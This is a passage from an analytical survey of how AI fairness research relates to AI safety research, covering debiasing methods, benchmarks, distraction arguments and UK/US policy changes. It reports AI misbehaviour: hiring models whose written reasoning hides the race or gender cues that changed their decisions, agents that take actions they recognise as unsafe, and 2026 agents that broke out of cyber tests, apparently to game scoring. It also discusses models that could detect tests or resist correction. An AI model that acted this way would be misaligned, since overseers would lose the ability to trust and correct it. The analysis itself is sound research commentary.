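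This is good evidence that a safety method can reduce discrimination, within limits. The study covers two races and two genders, and the prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

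The method has moved between fairness and safety research more than once. Earlier researchers developed "concept erasure" to remove protected attributes such as gender from a model's representations. Others later used a related edit to stop models from refusing requests, and Karvonen and Marks took their version from a paper on refusal. A survey of such edits that skipped fairness would omit part of their origin and one of their best practical tests. A survey should also warn readers that an edit similar to the one that removes race from a hiring decision can remove a model's safeguards.

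Researchers have also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into simpler features. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes a way to find and regulate features linked to gender, race and age in models that handle pictures and text. The autoencoder needs no labels for those attributes during training.

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a similar remedy but acknowledges that developers must train a new autoencoder for each model, that the method handles only attributes with two values, and that reducing one bias may amplify another. It also cites disappointing results from using autoencoders to steer models and make them forget information. Safety researchers who rely on autoencoders have as much reason as fairness researchers to read about these failures.

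### Monitoring, instructions and transfer

Some safety researchers propose to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Hiring bias offers an unusually clean test of this method because the experimenters know what changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when they altered only the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

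That warning about monitoring may not apply to every danger. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can easily invent a respectable reason for rejecting a résumé. On a harder task, it may need to write out its real steps to succeed. A model planning a complicated cyberattack might therefore leave more evidence than a model screening résumés with a bias.

Plain instructions seem unreliable for preventing both kinds of harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests of agents, which are models that take actions such as running code. In several tests, safety instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent, and agents often identified an action as unsafe but took it anyway. The hiring models likewise received clear instructions not to discriminate. The studies measure different things, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

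Progress on one problem doesn't automatically carry over to the other, and Silva and Oduro's evidence on speakers of African American English shows that a safety method can make bias worse. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares how models rank on nine benchmarks, including three on bias and three on jailbreaks. Many of the correlations between rankings were very low, and only the jailbreak benchmarks clearly agreed with one another. A developer therefore can't infer from a good jailbreak score that a model treats people equally.

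These low correlations are poor evidence for separate fields because the bias benchmarks did not form a distinct group. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) adds that existing tests of bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) define what they measure so differently that their scores can't be compared. These differences may explain some of the apparent lack of transfer.

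### Bias benchmarks and general capability

If more capable models became fair without special effort, a safety survey could leave bias to ordinary progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more capable models do better on many safety benchmarks. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 100 percent means the benchmark mostly measures capability, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on it.

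| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Making the same decision for different groups | 33.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Finding the answer when the text gives it | 76.8% |
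| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |

The two BBQ results show why the details of a benchmark matter. An ambiguous question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The disambiguated version states which man it is, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the disambiguated version as a measure of safety.

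They want machine learning researchers to define AI safety as a set of goals that are measurably separate from general capability. The bias benchmarks in the table's first three rows meet that definition. MT-Bench, a standard measure of alignment with human preferences, does not, and neither does GPQA, which researchers use in scalable oversight experiments. Someone who applied this rule strictly to a survey could more easily justify a chapter on bias than one on alignment as MT-Bench measures it.

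A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Random scores would have a low correlation too. The sample is also small. With 26 models, a rough calculation puts the 95 percent range for Discrim-Eval's correlation at about −6 to 64 percent, so a fairly strong link with capability is possible. The range for the disambiguated BBQ questions is about 54 to 89 percent.

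Later results suggest that such correlations depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure for an original set of 21 models, compared with 0.07 for 19 newer models and −0.16 for all 40. Models of similar capability differed in safety depending on which organisation had built them. The correlations for bias may also have shifted since 2024.

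*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models will use dangerous tools, such as those for biology or cyberattacks, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports preliminary evidence from some other tests that more capable agents misbehave more. On the evidence so far, developers can't count on greater capability to remove either discrimination or dangerous behaviour. Both need deliberate work, though the same could be said of many unrelated problems.

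*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79 percent measure safety only as a pass or failure rate, ignoring how severe the failures are. Such a rate can also hide who is harmed by them. Reporting results by group and by severity would help both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about disasters.

### Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

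The arguments so far concern shared methods and measurements. A bolder claim is that discrimination could itself help cause a catastrophe. If that is true, fairness research would belong even in a survey that defines AI safety in terms of catastrophic risk.

Bohdal and colleagues begin with a feedback loop like the one in Dobbe's policing example. A biased sentencing program keeps members of one group in prison longer, which may make them more likely to reoffend, and the next program is then trained on their records. Similar loops in hiring, lending and medicine could reinforce one another. In a simple model, bias is multiplied by a factor β with each generation of programs. Over ten generations, it would grow to about 2.6 times its original level if β is 1.1, or shrink to about a third if β is 0.9.

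Bohdal and colleagues then argue that an increasingly marginalised group will protest, and that institutions may be unable to respond because they have come to depend on the software. Combined with pressures such as climate change, the group's anger could lead to unrest or, in severe cases, civil war. If many countries were affected at once, this could threaten civilisation.

Each step is weaker than the one before. Researchers have found that models can amplify the bias in their training data, but Bohdal and colleagues call for a new science of how this amplification develops over repeated rounds, which suggests that nobody yet knows whether β stays above 1. The direction of bias can also change. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black and female candidates, which they probably would not have done if they had simply inherited and amplified past discrimination in hiring.

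Bohdal and colleagues support the link between marginalisation and collapse with historical examples, including the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the war in Syria. These examples show that inequality can contribute to upheaval, but they don't compare them with unequal societies that stayed stable. Their list also includes the Indian independence movement, which few people would call a catastrophe. Protest can lead to reform, and an unfair program that provokes protest may be easier to get rid of than one that nobody notices.

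Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general version of the argument. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She objects to treating the literatures on present harms and catastrophic risks as unrelated. As an example, she cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

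Her main example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has corrupted public debate, mass surveillance has spread, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and a few companies hold most of the power over AI. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't cooperate because nobody trusts anybody, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

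Discrimination appears in this story only briefly, as one of several violations of rights, and the rest of the story could unfold in much the same way without it. An enormous cyberattack sets off the collapse, and most researchers on catastrophic risk would already count such an attack as part of their subject. So the scenario makes a better case for including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption in a survey of catastrophic risk than for including fairness. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications.

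She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, replying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That example supports her claim that shocks travel quickly, but not the claim that recovery is impossible, since the world economy recovered. She leaves open how to identify the critical thresholds and calculate the combined risk.

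The accumulation argument is therefore a reason to look for links between present harms and catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that most fairness research belongs in a survey of catastrophic risk. A study of welfare software that drives thousands of families into debt and destroys their trust in government plausibly fits Kasirzadeh's account, while a study of a photo app that mislabels some users would be much harder to include.

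### Deception and loss of control

Even if discrimination and catastrophe share some causes, part of the research on catastrophic risk has no obvious counterpart in fairness research. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found some subjects, such as agents that collude, almost only in safety papers. Christiano's view that alignment is a separate technical problem would explain this difference.

Fairness auditors normally assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Buolamwini and Gebru could show the same portraits to three commercial programs and trust the error rates, because a face classifier cannot behave better for an auditor. A model that could recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass would break that assumption. The bias in the hiring models was superficially similar, since it appeared only when Karvonen and Marks added realistic detail to the prompt, but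 nothing in their results suggests that the models were concealing it. Added realism might help less against a deceptive model, which could look for any remaining clues that it was being tested.

The obstacles to correction also differ. Engineers who find a biased classifier can retrain or withdraw it, and if they don't, the reason is usually money or management. Researchers on loss of control study systems that might act to prevent engineers from correcting them.

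The acceptable rate of failure also differs. In fairness research, reducing a gap in interview rates to less than 2.5 points is a success, and researchers can measure errors across thousands of decisions and improve the next version. Critch, by contrast, imagines an operation that AI systems perform a million times and that could cause a disaster such as human extinction each time. For even a 55 percent chance of avoiding disaster, each operation would need to be 99.99994 percent safe.

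These differences justify leaving fairness out of a specialised survey of deception and control, but not out of a survey of technical AI safety as a whole. Most work in the field concerns interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training, where the methods and evidence overlap with those of fairness research.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 make it hard to describe the disagreement as one between present harms and future risks, as people on both sides often have. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

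METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That resembles reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had illustrated ten years earlier with a robot that switched off its vision. Agents that evade their restrictions now count as a present harm, like biased hiring software. The 2025 shallow review's definition of safety refers to future systems, so it fits such incidents poorly.

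The incidents don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Anyone worried about extinction still has to explain how a breach of computer systems could lead to something far worse, just as Bohdal and colleagues have to explain how biased software could lead to civil war. The argument about extinction has fewer steps, because agents that escape a test have already got around some of the controls meant to contain them. But the Anthropic breaches also had an ordinary organisational cause, badly configured tests. Raji and Dobbe's approach to accidents would cover that cause as readily as it covers Uber's failure to supervise its drivers.

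Surveyors also cannot replace the line between present and future with one based on the amount of harm already done. The Dutch benefits scandal ruined families and contributed to suicides, harms that are hard to rank below a breach of three organisations. A surveyor who wants to include the agent incidents and exclude the scandal could limit the survey to systems that act against the people supervising them. That boundary is clear, but it would also exclude ordinary robustness research and most accidents with self-driving cars.

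## Whether attention to one concern displaces the other

Two problems can compete for the same grants even when they share causes and remedies. Many critics of research on catastrophic risk think this is happening. They argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes into preventing human extinction is unavailable to help people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument and describe the result as "deferred justice", because equality is postponed until researchers have dealt with speculative risks.

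The editors of *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that attention to existential risk displaces attention to other concerns. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its statement that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

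Attention to fairness and bias could also displace attention to loss of control. If "AI safety" covers every harm, a government could announce a large safety programme, spend its whole budget on auditing hiring software, and do nothing about loss of control. Safety researchers who complain that their field's name is losing its meaning often fear something like this.

Both arguments assume that the two kinds of work draw on one budget. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants a year for AI research, six of them on bias. If it moves three of the six to research on extinction risk, bias research loses three grants. But if a new donor funds the three extinction grants with money that would otherwise have gone to asteroid research, bias research loses nothing, although its share of all the grants falls from 60 to 46 percent. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless we know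 where the money would otherwise have gone.

### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

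Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another's about the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

In the first experiment, the participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome is within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions.

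The existential headlines had an effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
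|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those would by luck have a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, so they adjusted their p-values. After the adjustment, the only clear effect in the table is a *rise* in concern about immediate harms.

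The one fall is harder to dismiss than its p-value alone would indicate, because it is in the rating where a fall seems most likely. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well find a biased hiring program less significant by comparison. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall, but its participants rated every statement, while those in the second experiment rated only one of each kind.

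The third experiment also leaves room for a small effect, since a rough calculation from its published figures puts the 95 percent range for the change in perceived impact at about −0.2 to +0.4 points. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points in perceived impact and a rise of about 0.2 in perceived likelihood. A large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a slight one is possible. Hoes made a similarly cautious claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

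The experiments also can't show what a year of such coverage does, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Asking about immediate harms reminded participants of them, so someone who would never have thought about biased software that day could still rate it as serious. The published results also treat immediate harms as one category, so people may have been thinking of job losses more than discrimination.

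The biggest gap in the experimental evidence concerns institutions. An editor who runs a story about extinction has less room for one about welfare software, and an official who spends a week on one risk can't spend it on another. The headlines in the experiments didn't displace other stories, so the experiments didn't test this kind of trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

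The experiments provide less evidence on whether attention to present harms displaces concern about existential risk, because the article gives regression results only for the existential headlines. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers some related evidence from testing messages on 1,063 people. The researchers argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs and harm to relationships and mental health. If they are right, talking about present harms might win support for regulation that also reduces catastrophic risk. However, some of the researchers work for campaign groups, and discrimination is not one of their three main examples.

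### Papers, people and money

What researchers choose to study is a more direct test of displacement than public opinion. In Silva and Oduro's counts, ethics papers fell from 90 percent of the combined safety and ethics papers in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025, although the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled.

Whether that amounts to displacement depends on who wrote the safety papers. Ethics lost about 1,000 papers to safety in 2025 if the conferences had room for only a fixed number on the two subjects together, but none if the safety papers came from people who would otherwise have worked on image recognition or translation. The growth of both fields makes a fixed total unlikely, but ethics might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable. Roytburg and Miller could use their data for a better test by counting how many people who published only on ethics in 2020 had moved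 to safety by 2025, and how many had gone the other way.

Their headcount is one of the few that cover both fields. Of the 20,690 authors they counted, 9,634 had published only on safety, 7,264 only on ethics, and 3,792 on both. These are counts of authors rather than jobs, so a student who helped with one paper in 2020 and then left research counts as much as someone who has worked on nothing else. People who publish only on forums or inside companies are left out.

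The definition matters even more. Only 27 percent of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels held up under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, compared with 81 percent of their ethics labels. If, for illustration, the same percentages applied to authors, there would be about 2,600 safety researchers and 5,900 ethics researchers. Safety would then have fewer than half as many people as ethics, rather than the third more it has under Roytburg and Miller's definition.

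A survey that defines AI safety broadly could prove the mirror-image argument right. A funder who reads that the field has 9,634 researchers may conclude that it needs no more help, although few of them work on catastrophic risk. A broad total can also hide shortages within AI ethics, because it doesn't show how few people study labour or policing. A survey can avoid both problems by giving separate figures for each subject.

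Funding is harder to trace than people. None of the studies that compare the two literatures counts it, and a fair comparison would need to apply one definition to both fields over several years. That would mean deciding, for example, whether a company team that stops a chatbot from repeating stereotypes belongs to safety, ethics or neither. Lists of grants from a few funders would not settle the matter either, because the distraction argument is about what those funders would have paid for instead. Both the distraction argument and its reverse therefore remain largely untested on funding.

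One version of the distraction argument concerns government hiring. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected to the British government's plan to recruit technical experts "at start-up speed". They feared that officials would get advice from people who understood frontier models (the most advanced ones) but knew little about the people AI affects.

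Narrow expertise has caused such failures before, they argued. Engineers designed car safety around the average male body, which left women much more likely to die in crashes. The makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, did not make sure the devices were accurate for darker-skinned patients, and during the COVID pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low levels in these patients. These examples make a good case for hiring a wider range of experts, but they don't show that the government's new recruits took jobs or money from anyone working on present harms.

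### Bias in two editions of the safety report

Official reports are one place where a change in attention leaves a written record. The governments at the 2023 summit, held at Bletchley Park, set up a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Its first full edition was the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A second followed thirteen months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Their contents lists show how much space each risk received:

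| Approximate pages | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All the listed risks | 87 | 51 |
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 9 | 7 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | 21 | no sections |

Roytburg and Miller's claim that such reports largely neglect bias is based only on the January 2025 edition, and it is wrong about that edition. The edition has a separate section on bias, which is longer than the average for the thirteen risks and nearly as long as the section on loss of control.

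The section was also substantial, covering discrimination by race, gender, age, disability, culture and political opinion. It traced the causes from data collection to the use of the finished system. One example was a model meant to support pregnant women in rural Malawi, which would fail if trained on data from mothers in urban Canada. The writers drew on fairness research and pointed out gaps in it. They noted that papers at the 2023 FAccT conference were twice as likely to address race and gender as age.

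Dobbe criticized the same edition on different grounds in a response he published within a week or so of its release. He observed that Bengio and his co-writers listed risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how they had chosen it. He also objected to the glossary, which defined the safety of a system as avoiding harmful outputs, and a "system" as models plus other software. That definition leaves out the users, so it draws attention away from remedies such as training staff, changing work rules or banning a use altogether.

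The report did recommend system safety at the start of its risk management chapter. Dobbe welcomed this but noted that the recommendation was missing from the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. By his standard, a survey can therefore give bias a full section and still leave out some of the best remedies for it.

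Roytburg and Miller's claim fits the 2026 edition much better. That edition has no section on bias, though the subject may come up under other headings. Bengio writes in his foreword that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the previous edition also addressed bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The writers intend the report to complement assessments of these broader concerns, such as one by a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

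This answers part of Dobbe's complaint, because readers now learn what is missing and where they might find it. (Dobbe is among the informal reviewers thanked in the 2026 edition.) But the foreword doesn't explain whom the team consulted or why they wanted a narrower scope.

The stated rule doesn't clearly exclude bias either. The 2026 edition covers scams, fake intimate images and effects on jobs, all of which are already happening. The 2025 edition described new and subtler kinds of bias in general-purpose systems, including different answers for users who write in different dialects. Dialect bias seems as much a product of recent AI as the usefulness of models to scammers.

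The section on loss of control does not seem to have simply taken over the space. It also became shorter, although its share of the pages on risk rose from about 11 to 16 percent. Hostility between the two communities does not easily explain the decision either. Carina Prunkl was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and she and Whittlestone had argued against dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones. The writing group also included Casper, Kasirzadeh and Stix, who have all argued for connecting the two sides.

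Still, the case supports the institutional version of the distraction argument better than the experiments do. To justify their focus, Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out frontier risks but also recognised fairness, privacy and human rights. Before the Bletchley summit, Vallor and Luger had warned that its scope would exclude systems that officials called low-risk but that were already hurting people. Two years after the summit, frontier risks had their own report, and its writers were relying on other bodies to cover the rest.

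### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain announced a similar change on 14 February 2025, a year before the second report, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will now focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

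How much this changed is unclear. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, reported it as a loss. But Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work. If they were right, there was little work on bias to drop, and the announcement mainly ruled out future work on it.

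Outside experts were still worried. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The AI Now Institute, another research group, saw a turn towards defence and pointed out that advanced models carry their own security risks.

Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have displaced concern about bias here. Fraud and child abuse images are present harms, and the government chose them because they are crimes. They also resemble the near-term security risks that the House of Lords listed when it warned against being distracted by talk of apocalypse: cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. Officials can accept that warning and focus on crime without addressing discrimination.

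Ten days after the renaming, the government told Parliament why the institute mattered. According to the text on Parallel Parliament (2025), it cited the new *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Officials can use one chapter of a survey and ignore another. That edition of the report had a section on bias, but including the subject had not kept it on the government's list.

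The institute still had its new name in February 2026, when it provided staff for the report's second edition.

### The American changes

In the United States, safety and fairness lost official support together. In January 2025, President Trump ordered that AI systems be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That March, according to Biometric Update, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a revised agreement to the organisations working with its AI Safety Institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and told scientists to prioritise reducing ideological bias.

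The safety institute itself seemed to be at risk. In February, Fortune (2025) discussed possible deep cuts and suggested they would suit an administration that put innovation first. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre stayed within NIST and became the industry's main contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025).

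In July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents it alongside his earlier orders to end diversity programmes. The administration thus treated political slant as a form of bias while opposing much of the work that fairness researchers do on bias. Concern about political slant needn't conflict with that work. The 2025 safety report treated political slant as one of several kinds of bias, and Karvonen and Marks found hiring models that favoured Black and female candidates, which would presumably interest critics of diversity programmes.

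On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it new goals in measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. The consortium had started with more than 280 partner organisations. One of its six task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST says this group will work on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and resistance to attack, but doesn't list unequal treatment. The group's aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

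### Displacement or politics

NIST deleted the terms "safety" and "fairness" in the same revision, which suggests that research on catastrophic risk had not displaced fairness in Washington. If it had, one would expect safety to have gained what fairness lost. NIST more likely deleted both because the administration disliked regulation and diversity programmes and associated both kinds of research with its opponents.

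The American administration dropped the language of safety, and fairness research did not benefit. This is also evidence against a hope behind the distraction argument, that governments would attend to present harms if they heard less about extinction.

A revision that removes "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together could, however, support a political version of the opposite worry, described in *Alignment and safety part one*, that work on bias made all of AI safety easier to dismiss as "woke". The revision fits equally well with a general dislike of rules for the industry, which would have hurt safety work however it was defined. We would need to know how officials chose the words to tell which explanation is right.

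Catastrophic-risk research had an advantage over fairness research in both countries because it overlaps with national security. Governments that stopped talking about "safety" kept testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Work on scheming or loss of control has less of that protection, and work on discrimination has almost none. This may explain why fairness lost more in Britain even though nobody argued that extinction mattered more. The British government justified its choice by saying it needed to study "the most serious risks", a priority many safety researchers would share, but it counted fraud among those risks as well as weapons.

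The 2026 report is the clearest case in which a survey's own writers narrowed the subject. The writing team had full discretion over the contents, and decided that a report on frontier risks would be more useful and that others could cover bias. Whether anyone loses by this depends on how well the United Nations panel covers bias, and on whether officials who read the safety report also read the panel's work.
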